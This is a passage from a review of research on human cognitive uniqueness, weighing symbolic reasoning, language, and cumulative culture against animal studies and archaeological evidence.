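*Darwin's mistake* attributes the human difference to the degree to which minds approximate a physical symbol system. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, asked how this fits with the claim that human and animal minds differ in kind. Penn and colleagues answered that the two claims describe different levels. Species differ by degree in how closely their mental representations resemble those of a symbol system, but only minds that come close enough can reason in the ways humans do.

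This is a threshold effect, which makes the position less opposed to Darwin's than the title suggests. Penn and colleagues say that all biological differences are ultimately matters of degree and, like Suddendorf, trace the gap to the extinction of intermediate species. They titled their reply *Darwin's triumph*. But they also think that animals lack some components altogether, such as a separation between roles and the things that fill them, and this part of their claim describes a missing mechanism rather than a threshold.

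Two commentators complained that the hypothesis does not explain much. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected that an ability to reinterpret relations is just another name for the abilities it is supposed to explain. The linguist Derek Bickerton compared the hypothesis to Molière's joke that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive" property.

Penn and colleagues offer a computer model called LISA as a possible mechanism. It represents "John loves Mary" in a network of simulated neurons by making the units for John fire in time with those for the lover, and the units for Mary fire in time with those for the loved. Changing the timing swaps the roles without changing the units. Many species already use synchronised firing for other purposes, so human ancestors could have adapted it for this one. Because such a network is difficult to build, Penn and colleagues also predict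 that a larger brain or more processing capacity would not produce the ability on its own. They admit that LISA covers only a small part of human thought and that the evidence for synchrony is incomplete. The model makes a new mechanism plausible, but it does not show when the change happened or whether it was quick.

### What would count as a counterexample

Wasserman also complained that Penn and colleagues had dismissed the existing tests without saying which results would satisfy them. In response, they proposed seventeen experiments that could prove them wrong. In one, an animal watches someone open a box by pressing three buttons in the order 2-1-3 and then receives a box with three bolts, which open in the same order. In another, an animal learns how five positions in a small tray correspond to positions in a large sandbox, and then must find food using five new ones. Most of the tests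 require an animal to apply a structure to unfamiliar material, without the long training that might let it learn each answer separately.

Four of the seventeen concern other minds. In one, a scrub-jay would learn that one of two mirror-like barriers is see-through from its own side, and then hide food while a rival watched. To choose the safer barrier, it would have to infer from its own experience what the rival could see.

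Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) later applied similar logic to great apes in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*. Some apes discovered that a solid-looking barrier was see-through, while others learned that a similar barrier was opaque. All then watched a film in which someone moved an object while another person was behind such a barrier. The apes that knew the barrier as opaque tended to look where the person behind it would wrongly expect the object to be. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule about visible behaviour cannot easily explain the difference between them. This is strong evidence against the claim that no animal reasons about what others see, though the experiment measured glances rather than choices and tested only one kind of inference.

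In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting clues about where food was. The animals kept to their first choice when the new clue was weaker and changed their minds when it was stronger. They also discounted a clue after learning that it was misleading, which suggests that they can weigh evidence about evidence. However, belief revision is not among the seventeen tests, and all the clues concerned the location of food. The study does not show that chimpanzees can transfer a structure from one situation to another that looks different, as the tests of analogy require.

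### Mental programs and geometric shapes

In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022) proposed a different version of the symbolic explanation, in which humans have several internal languages for domains such as mathematics, music and shape. Each language has a small set of symbols that the mind can combine and recombine into programs. A square, for example, takes a short program: draw a line, turn through a right angle, and repeat until there are four sides. An irregular four-sided figure needs a longer program because it has to specify each side and angle separately. If people store shapes as programs, they should find regular shapes easier to remember and compare.

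Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues had tested this idea in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021). Participants saw six four-sided figures and had to find the one with a corner out of place. The corner was always displaced by the same amount, but people found the odd figure much more easily when the shapes had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. French adults and kindergarten children showed this effect, as did Himba adults in Namibia with no formal schooling. Baboons learned to pick out the odd figure, but regularity did not help them even after extensive training. An artificial neural network trained to recognise images matched the baboons' pattern of errors, but matching the human pattern required a model with discrete geometric properties.

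Cantlon and Piantadosi question whether such results reveal a missing symbolic ability, since too little memory could also prevent a species from learning a mental procedure. The proposal also leaves open whether one new ability to build programs served every domain at once or the internal languages evolved separately.

Later work on crows makes it harder to treat the geometric effect as a sign of human uniqueness. In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) trained carrion crows to find the odd one out among six shapes, then tested them on four-sided figures. From the start, the crows did better with regular figures than with irregular ones. Either crows also have something like a symbolic language for shapes, or a mind can be sensitive to regularity without one. In both cases, the baboon results are weak evidence about what all non-human minds lack.

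## Language as the human difference

Language is an obvious candidate for a single change that produced human thought, since every human society has it and no community of other apes does. This theory makes three claims: only humans have language, our ancestors acquired it abruptly, and it improved thinking in general. Each claim needs its own evidence, because language could be unique to humans and still have developed over a million years, or it could have appeared suddenly and changed only how people communicate.

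### Which part of language is unique

No other living species has anything like a full human language, so the dispute is over which parts of it other animals lack. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, distinguished a broad language faculty from a narrow one. Their broad faculty includes the systems that perceive and produce speech or signs, the concepts that people express, and *recursion*, the application of an operation to its own output. Their narrow faculty is whatever belongs to language alone, and they proposed that it contains only recursion. Recursion lets a speaker put "It is raining" inside "Mary thinks that it is raining", put the result inside another sentence, and so build an unlimited number of sentences from a limited vocabulary. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) objected that much of grammar, such as agreement between words, is not recursive.

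Recursion is also good evidence that people understand language by applying rules. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, gives the example of "great-grandmother", to which a speaker can keep adding "great". Memory is finite, so listeners cannot have memorised every such phrase, and anyone who understands one they have not memorised must be using a rule.

People fall well short of unlimited recursion in practice. Few can follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", and Cantlon and Piantadosi note that some languages do not place sentences inside one another. Chomsky and others have since proposed a simpler operation, *Merge*, which joins two elements into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (Palazzolo, 2025) illustrates it with "bought the book". Merge first forms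 {the, book} and then {bought, {the, book}}. On this view even a three-word phrase is recursive, so a language without embedded sentences still uses recursion. But the argument assumes that speakers build such phrases two pieces at a time.

Understanding a sentence certainly requires some grouping of words. In "Emma saw the pirate with binoculars", either Emma or the pirate may have the binoculars. Both readings have the same words in the same order, so they differ in which words the listener groups together.

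In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon treated symbols as more basic than grammar. A dog can learn that the word "walk" goes with walks, but the link fades if the two stop occurring together. A symbol, in Deacon's sense, also belongs to a system of symbols, and its meaning depends partly on how it combines with the others. His main example was a pair of chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, who learned keyboard signs for foods, drinks and the actions of giving and pouring. After long training on which signs could be paired, they paired signs for new foods correctly almost at once. Deacon concluded that apes can cross the threshold from association to symbols with a great deal of help. In his account, humans cross it easily because brains and language gradually evolved together.

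### What a bonobo understood

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues compared a human child, Alia, with Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up hearing English and using a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months, the average length of Alia's utterances rose from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, which are the smallest meaningful units of a language ("cats" has two). Kanzi's average stayed at 1.15. Two bonobos and a chimpanzee studied by Lyn, Greenfield and Savage-Rumbaugh (2011) also rarely combined more than three elements, and they used single symbols far more often than children of a similar age do.

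Kanzi understood much more language than he produced. Researchers gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough to be new to him, such as putting pine needles in the refrigerator. For 416 of these, the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror to avoid giving him cues. In *Comprehension and Production in Early Language Development*, a commentary on the study, Bates (1993) accepted that Kanzi's comprehension was close to that of a two-year-old about to begin using full sentences.

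The best test of Kanzi's grammar was 20 pairs of requests in which only word order determined what to do, such as "Pour the Coke in the lemonade" and "Pour the lemonade in the Coke". Schoenemann (2022), in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, reports that the original team scored 31 of the 40 responses as correct, seven as partly correct and two as reversed. By Schoenemann's own count, Kanzi got both requests right in 14 pairs. A listener who knew the words but chose between the two arrangements at random would get both right in about five.

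The psychologist Clive Wynne called this scoring extremely generous. For example, when Kanzi was asked to pour juice in the egg, he sniffed and shook the bowl with the egg in it, and complied only after the experimenter repeated and reworded the request. At least two of the responses scored as partly correct also look like reversals. For instance, when he was asked to pour water on a rock, he put the rock in the water. But Kanzi very probably did use word order, because a listener who ignored it should reverse requests about as often as he carries them out correctly, and Kanzi reversed few even under stricter scoring.

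Grouping words was harder for Kanzi. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* describes a reanalysis by the linguist Robert Truswell of requests such as "Fetch the oil and the tomato". To obey, the listener has to treat "the oil and the tomato" as one unit that is the object of "fetch". Kanzi's accuracy on these requests was far below his usual level, as Truswell expected of a listener who can connect only one of the nouns to the verb. However, only 18 requests were suitable for the analysis. Limited memory could also explain the failure, as Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest, because a listener who forgets part of a phrase cannot work out its structure.

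### Nested sequences in monkeys and crows

Experiments with meaningless symbols can test grouping without requiring an animal to learn words. In one, people and macaques learned to touch brackets on a screen in a nested order, with one pair inside another, as in { ( ) }. They then ordered new combinations, either by nesting one pair inside the other or by following a simpler rule about position. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that American adults, American children and Indigenous Amazonian adults all tended to nest the new symbols. The macaques did so only after extra training. Crows did at least as well as the macaques on the same task.

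Children with better working memory were more likely to nest the symbols. This fits the view that hierarchical thinking grows with memory, and makes it unlikely that nesting depends on an operation found only in humans. But putting one pair of brackets inside another is a minimal case of recursion. An animal might learn to close the most recently opened bracket first without being able to handle deeper levels, and brackets have no meanings to combine. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that only humans can handle nested order, but they do not show whether another species could use it to build meanings.

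### Combined calls in the wild

If wild animals combined calls the way language combines words, the meaning of a combination would depend on the meanings of its parts and how they were put together. Linguists call this *compositionality*. It is *trivial* if the meanings of the parts add up, as in "danger" and "come here", and *nontrivial* if one part changes the meaning of another, as "pumpkin" does in "pumpkin pie".

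Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for both kinds of compositionality in bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, they made 700 recordings and noted about 300 details of the circumstances of each, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. They used these details to map the calls, placing those made in similar circumstances close together. Four combinations of two calls appeared to be compositional, three of them nontrivially. One was a peep, roughly "I would like to", followed by a whistle, roughly "let's stay together". Bonobos used this pair in tense social situations such as sex and displays of dominance.

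Klinedinst pointed out that the four combinations share no general rule. Anyone who understands "bad dancer" can understand "bad singer", but knowing what a peep adds to a whistle does not help predict the meaning of any other pair. Each combination could be a call that bonobos learn or inherit as a whole.

Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) then showed in *Structure without semantics* that the original analysis often produces significant results from random data. They replaced the recorded circumstances with random values and ran the analysis 10,000 times. It gave a significant result in 34.5% of the runs, and in 84.3% when they kept the gaps in the original records. They also shuffled the labels on the real calls. In about 26% of the shuffles, the types of call were at least as well separated as in the real data, so the observed separation could easily be due to chance. This second test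 covered single calls as well as combinations, so it suggests that the data are too noisy to show what combinations mean, not that bonobos' combinations mean nothing.

Bonobos get information from strings of calls. Clay and Zuberbühler (2011), in *Bonobos Extract Meaning from Call Sequences*, taught four captive bonobos to expect kiwi in one place and apples, which they like less, in another. After hearing a recording of calls from another bonobo that had found one of these foods, the animals searched more in the place where they had learned to expect that food. A listener could do this without grammar, by noticing which calls were most common in the string.

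The strongest case for compositionality in animals comes from the Japanese tit, a small bird. Its "ABC" call makes others look for danger, its "D" call makes them approach, and "ABC-D" makes them do both and mob a predator. They respond less when experimenters play the two parts in reverse. To test whether the birds had memorised the combination, experimenters replaced D with the equivalent call of the willow tit, which often feeds alongside them. The Japanese tits responded much as they did to their own ABC-D, although they were unlikely to have heard the mixture before. Klinedinst warns that related birds in Europe respond to the mobbing calls of a species they never meet, so some of this recognition may be inborn. He suggests repeating the test with Japanese tits that have never lived near willow tits.

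The claim that language sets humans apart is still defensible, but in a narrower form than first proposed. Apes can learn symbols and use word order, and monkeys and crows can learn nested sequences, but nobody has shown that another species freely combines meaningful units into larger ones. It is unclear whether other animals lack a mechanism for this or have the mechanism but too little memory to use it.

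### One mutation or several

Merge is the basis of the best-known argument that language appeared abruptly. Proponents hold that Merge could not have evolved in stages, because a mind either can join two elements and reuse the result or it cannot. Bolhuis, Chomsky and two colleagues (2014) dated the origin of language to about 70,000 to 100,000 years ago and argued that the capacity has not changed since. Robert Berwick and Chomsky later developed a version in which a single mutation rewired the brain of one individual, from whom all living people descend.

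An ability can be all or nothing in use and still depend on many genes. Finishing a spear, for example, is all or nothing, but the accuracy it requires can develop gradually. The stronger argument for a single mutation is that several would not have had enough time to spread through the population.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested that argument by accepting Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and working out what followed. They split the question in two. How likely is a mutation of a given benefit to occur at all, and how likely is it to spread to everyone once it has occurred? They measured the benefit by *s*, the proportional increase in offspring, so a mutation with *s* = 1 doubles the number of offspring.

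Most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear by chance because the first carrier may die young or have no children. In the model, a helpful mutation with benefit *s* has a chance of about 1 − *e*^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)) of spreading to everyone, unless the population is very small. Large benefits are rare, and the model assumes that the share of helpful mutations with a benefit of at least *s* is *e*^(−30*s*). The table applies these two formulas to four sizes of benefit.

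| Increase in offspring | Share of helpful mutations at least this good | Chance of spreading to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | about 1 in 8,000 | 23% |
| 100% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring is about five times as likely to spread as one that adds 10%, but it is so rare that this advantage hardly matters. When de Boer and colleagues simulated mutations accumulating to a total benefit of 100%, getting there in a single step was never close to realistic. It usually took a fairly small number of mutations, and almost every run included at least one with a benefit between 10% and 40%.

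The figure of 30 in the formula is uncertain because it comes from a small set of data on viruses. The data suggested a value between 37 and 53, and the researchers chose 30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. If the average helpful mutation were ten times as beneficial in humans as the model assumes, doublings would make up 5% of helpful mutations and a single step would be plausible. The result also depends on the assumption that the mutation gave a huge benefit. A mutation that supplied Merge and at first gave only 10% more offspring would pass both tests easily, but then something else would have to explain the great change in human life.

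Several mutations can spread through a population at the same time, so they need not take long. In a companion paper, de Boer (2020) concluded that complex traits can evolve rapidly if populations are not too large and selection stays constant. The model therefore undermines the argument for a single mutation without showing that language developed slowly. The available dates do not show how long language took to emerge either. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) gives a range of 100,000 to 1,000,000 years ago, which is far too wide to settle the question. Language could still have emerged abruptly, but nothing in the biology requires that it did.

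The single-mutation account also depends on language having helped people think. The first person with the mutation would have had nobody to talk to, so if it helped only with conversation, it would have brought little benefit until others had it too. In the model, a mutation is much less likely to spread when its benefit depends on how many people share it. Berwick and Chomsky avoid this problem by treating language as primarily a tool for private thought.

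### Thinking without language

There are other cases like the man with brain damage who had lost the use of sentences but still managed his family's finances. Fedorenko and colleagues review many people with severe aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, who had trouble with both words and grammar. Some could still do arithmetic, plan, solve problems of logic and cause, find their way around and understand what someone else believed. Other patients lose some of these abilities, since damage often extends to neighbouring parts of the brain. But if an ability depended on language, nobody who had lost language should keep it.

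Brain imaging of healthy people gives the same result. Researchers first locate a person's *language network*, a set of areas mostly in the left hemisphere, by finding where sentences produce more activity than a control such as strings of invented words. They then measure the network's activity during other tasks. It responds when people read, listen, speak or write, but barely responds when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's thoughts. Those tasks use other areas, some right next to the network.

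Language can also survive when reasoning is impaired, as in some patients with dementia. Another example, from Fedorenko and colleagues, is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that causes intellectual disability but leaves the basic command of words and grammar intact.

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have the features of an efficient code for communication. Common words tend to be short, and related words tend to be close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. In a sample of 37 languages, related words were closer together than in randomly reordered versions of the same sentences. Ambiguity, which Chomsky took as a sign that language is not designed for communication, lets speakers reuse short words when the context makes the meaning clear. This part of the case is less direct, because a language that evolved for conversation could still have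 improved thought, and sentences that are easy to say aloud may also be easy to say silently.

Watumull replied in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* that language creates thoughts rather than expressing existing ones. That may be true of some thoughts, but it does not explain how people with severe aphasia can still reason about cause and effect.

Language could still be necessary for building these abilities in childhood. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that in young children, the language network is already separate from the areas used for reasoning. The evidence starts at about age four, though, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what those areas do while a toddler is learning to talk.

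Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign provide a better test, because some spend years with little or no access to a language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that this harms many aspects of their mental development and delays some kinds of reasoning, but that they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes. Complex thought therefore does not require a full language. It may still require symbols of some kind, since many of these children invent gestures to communicate with their families.

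### What particular words add

Words improve some kinds of thinking, and number is the best-studied case. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) showed Pirahã adults a row of objects and asked them to lay out the same number. They did well when they could line up their objects with the row, but made errors when the experimenter hid the row first. Without number words, they could recognise an exact match but had trouble remembering an exact quantity. Fedorenko and Gibson, two of Frank's co-authors, later argued that language is mainly for communication.

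The Pirahã live in a society with little use for counting, which could also explain their errors. A study of deaf adults in Nicaragua by Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) helps separate the two explanations. These adults had never learned a conventional language and communicated through gestures of their own, but they used money and lived among people who counted. They still could not reliably match sets of more than three objects or show the right number of fingers for them. Living among people who count was evidently not enough for them to do these tasks, and they seem to have lacked a learned counting routine.

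Words for mental states may have a similar effect. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults who had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language in its early years, when it had few signs for thinking and knowing. Many failed tests of whether they understood that another person could hold a false belief, while younger signers, who used more of these signs, did better. Two years later, the older group had learned more of the signs and improved on the tests. More conversation could explain some of that improvement, but the timing fits the idea that the vocabulary helped.

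These findings are compatible with the evidence from aphasia. The word "nine" is a single symbol that stands for nine objects, and Fedorenko and colleagues note that the digit 9 does the same without engaging the language network. People may need to learn such symbols from others, usually through language, but may then be able to use them without it. Labels also help children and token-trained chimpanzees match relations, and this could work in the same way.

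The third claim therefore fails as an account of a general threshold. Number words help with number and words for belief help with understanding beliefs, but a community can have a complete grammar without either. If the first speakers gained new abilities this way, they gained them one domain at a time, as people invented the words. Language could still have raised many abilities by letting people pass on what they knew, but that benefit would have grown over generations as knowledge accumulated.

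## Culture as the human difference, and the archaeological record

Someone who learns to count with words learns a routine that other people invented. According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, people acquire most human abilities this way. On this view, individual humans differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from others, and the knowledge that earlier generations built up accounts for the rest of the difference. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, inferred that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

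Young children are poor inventors. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, report that when children have to make a tool on their own, such as a hook from a piece of wire, they do no better than other flexible tool-using species until they are eight or nine. A crow has made such a hook. But two-year-olds quickly learn to use a tool by watching someone else, and children even copy steps that have no effect, such as tapping a box before raking out a reward.

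Copying without understanding is useful when nobody knows why a procedure works. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that Amazonian cooks grate, wash and leave to stand. This removes cyanide, which can take years to cause visible harm. A cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong at first, so copying every step is safer than reasoning about which ones matter.

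### Inborn social skills or better learning

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who worked on the 2007 study, thinks that humans evolved specialised skills for communicating, learning from others and understanding what others intend. These skills appear early in childhood and let the child learn what else the group knows. If he is right, the transition was domain-specific, and its effects spread to other domains through culture.

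Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who both study cultural evolution, put more weight on general learning ability and on how many people share what they know. In a 2014 experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues, people learned to use unfamiliar image-editing software from earlier participants. Over ten rounds, skill improved when each learner could learn from five predecessors, but not when each had only one. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that people acquire even some of their social learning skills from their culture, much as they learn to read.

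The two kinds of ability may also have evolved together. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that zoo-living Sumatran orangutans, whose species is more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than zoo-living Bornean orangutans. This fits the idea that natural selection for learning from others also improves an animal's ability to learn alone. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that even theories based on inborn social skills rely on general memory and learning to explain how children absorb so much.

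### Children and apes on the same tests

If inborn social skills come first, children at some age should outperform apes on social tasks but not on physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues tested this prediction with 105 German children aged two and a half, and with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in African and Indonesian sanctuaries. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, including following a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, following someone's gaze and copying the solution to a problem.

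| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills rather than simply more general intelligence. But the averages make this contrast look clearer than it was. About two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from the social learning score, which rested on only three trials. The two groups' tie on causality also depends on a single trial, in which participants had to pull in a reward with a stick, and 74% of chimpanzees but only 23% of children succeeded. On the other three causal tasks,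 children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accepted that the human advantage might therefore be a better understanding of hidden causes in general, including the thoughts behind other people's actions.

The physical tasks may also be too coarse to detect differences in general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose scores were largely comparable to the apes'. If the tests barely separate baboons from chimpanzees, whose brains are at least twice as large, a tie between chimpanzees and children is weak evidence that they have the same general capacity.

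Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) raise a different objection in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, while most of the apes had not. The two groups also differed in age and in how researchers recruited and tested them. In an earlier study of pointing, two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children, but the researchers averaged their scores with those of apes raised in institutions. When Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011) gave tests like Herrmann's to apes raised in close communication with people, these apes also scored much like the children, and their advantage over other apes was greatest in communication.

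Herrmann and colleagues considered whether human testers put the apes at a disadvantage. The apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, so nervousness probably does not explain the gap. A lifetime of practice might. A child with a strong general ability to learn would also pick up social skills first if most of its experience was social, so the results do not clearly favour Tomasello's version over Henrich's.

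### A box with three stages

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) tested whether groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys could build on what their members had discovered. They gave each group a box with three rewards. Sliding a door released the first reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to release a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The animals received carrot, apple and then grapes, and the children received increasingly attractive stickers.

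Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached the last stage within two and a half hours. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did so in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53. In four other chimpanzee groups, Dean and colleagues first trained a female to open all three stages, but this did not greatly improve the others' performance.

The children treated solving the box as a shared activity. They gave each other instructions 23 times, such as "push that button there", and gave away 215 stickers. The chimpanzees and capuchins did neither. Every child who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied what others did. Seven of the eight who never got past the start had no such help. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and generosity.

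But they had not tested children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time. Nine reached the last stage, most of them twice, although each child had at most 20 minutes. The difference between these nine and the 15 who reached it in groups could easily be due to chance. Being in a group helped mainly with getting started, as 19 of the children tested alone never opened the first stage, compared with eight of those in groups.

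This result poses a problem for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. If a quarter of children can solve the box alone and almost no chimpanzees can solve it in company, part of the difference must come from something other than learning from the group. Children may simply have more experience with buttons and dials. Motivation could matter too. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asked whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for sweets.

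### What animals can learn but not invent

Whether animals have cumulative culture depends partly on the definition. Reindl and colleagues distinguish a process-based definition, which requires only that a behaviour improves as animals pass it on, from a product-based one, which also requires a result that no individual could invent alone. Homing pigeons meet the first definition. When experimenters repeatedly replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer, the pairs found more efficient routes than fixed pairs or solitary birds did. The pigeons don't meet the second definition, because a single bird could in principle have found the same route.

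Two studies from 2024 addressed the stricter definition. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) installed a kind of vending machine in two chimpanzee enclosures in Zambia. To get peanuts, an animal had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while inserting the ball, and push it back. None of 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned the skill over the next two months. All 14 had watched at least nine successful attempts, and chimpanzees who had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. But one chimpanzee, Renate, saw 406 successes and never managed one.

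Bumblebees can do something similar. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one to reach sugar. No bee in three colonies opened it without a demonstrator, even though one colony had 72 hours of access over 24 days. Of 15 bees that foraged with a trained partner, five learned to open it. All five had followed partners that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, so a bee close behind would have made the same movement without understanding or imitating it.

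These experiments refute the claim that only humans can learn from others what they could not work out alone, although the animals might have solved the tasks alone with more time. They do not show that knowledge accumulated, because humans designed both tasks and trained the first performers, and the researchers did not look at whether later learners improved on what they had learned. The bee result suggests that this kind of learning is not what makes human culture unusual, since an insect with about a million neurons can do it.

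Wild chimpanzees show some evidence of cumulative culture. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) used genetic data to trace past migration between chimpanzee populations across Africa. Populations that used the most complex sets of tools tended to be genetically linked, even when they now live far apart. Migrating females may have brought techniques that their new groups combined with those already in use. The evidence is indirect, but Henrich and Muthukrishna would expect this pattern if contact between groups matters.

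### The revolution that archaeologists expected

If human culture took off suddenly, archaeologists should find many kinds of complex behaviour appearing together. For a long time they thought they had found this in Europe, where finely made blades, bone tools, ornaments, figurines and cave paintings become common from about 45,000 to 40,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* was replacing the Neanderthals. Archaeologists called this the "human revolution". Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago had reorganised the brain, perhaps by making fully modern language possible.

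Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that this mistook the arrival of modern humans in Europe for the origin of modern behaviour. They reviewed much older evidence from Africa, including blades and pigment use from more than 250,000 years ago, shellfish gathering from about 140,000 years ago and bone tools from about 100,000 years ago. These innovations appeared at widely separated times and places, which suggested that people in Africa had developed modern behaviour gradually and later taken it elsewhere.

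Discoveries since then have pushed some dates back. In 2021, archaeologists reported shell beads at least 142,000 years old from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco. Some recent work still dates the supposed leap to long after these beads were made. Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska (2024), in *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*, for example, place a pivotal moment in human cognition around 80,000 years ago.

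Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed two more decades of finds in *The revolution that still isn't* (2023). They found no point at which all the innovations appeared together, but they rejected a steady build-up across Africa. Innovations appeared in some regions and not others, and some lasted for thousands of years before vanishing. In southern Africa, for example, two distinctive styles of toolmaking flourished between about 77,000 and 59,000 years ago, and neither led to continuous progress. If a permanent improvement in the brain had produced these innovations, they should not have disappeared. Scerri and Will think changes in population size and contact between populations explain the pattern better.

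### When tools became too complex to invent alone

Stone tools provide a longer record. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the distinct steps in stone toolmaking methods from the past 3.3 million years. For comparison, they counted the steps in tools made by other primates, in flaking by inexperienced people, and in simulations of random flaking. None of the comparison cases took more than six steps.

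Until about 1.8 million years ago, methods for making stone tools stayed within that range. Between then and 600,000 years ago, they took four to seven steps, only slightly more than an individual might discover. After that, some took as many as 18. Paige and Perreault concluded that people were by then relying on knowledge built up over generations. The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated around that time or later, so both lineages may have inherited this ability.

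The simplest tools are consistent with this reading. William Snyder and colleagues (2022) gave people with no knowledge of stone toolmaking suitable rock and a puzzle that required cutting. The participants rediscovered several of the earliest techniques without instruction. The upper limit of what one person can invent alone is less certain, because nobody can run an experiment in which a person spends a lifetime trying to invent a difficult method.

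### What objects reveal about minds

A surviving tool shows the minimum its maker could do. Someone who made a tool in 18 steps could learn and carry out a long procedure, though not necessarily describe it in words. Beads suggest that people cared how others saw them, and perhaps that a necklace had an agreed meaning. But the beads do not show what that meaning was or whether their makers had grammar.

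The absence of an object is much weaker evidence about what people could do than its presence. Wood, leather, string and songs rarely survive, and people may have been able to make something but had no reason to. The earliest writing is little more than 5,000 years old, yet children from societies that never had writing learn to read at school. An archaeologist who had only the objects might wrongly conclude that the human brain changed when writing began.

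Living people offer another way to date the underlying ability. Genetic estimates suggest that the ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from other human populations more than 200,000 years ago. All living populations have full languages, and their children can learn any other society's skills. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had the necessary capacity. This explanation does not require a mutation 50,000 years ago, although a change after the separation remains possible because later interbreeding could have spread a useful gene between populations.

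### A threshold that belongs to a population

If culture has a threshold, it may depend on the number of people who learn from each other as well as on how accurately they copy. Henrich worked out an example in a 2004 paper on Tasmania. In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary by an amount β, so a few people surpass their model through luck or insight. With *N* learners, the average level of skill changes each generation by

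β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α.

In a small population the change is negative and the skill decays. In a large one, somebody is likely to improve on the best existing version, and everyone then copies that person. The population needs about 620 learners to stop the skill from declining if α is seven times β, and about 1,700 if α is eight times β. A few births, or a new path between two valleys, could therefore turn a skill's slow loss into slow growth.

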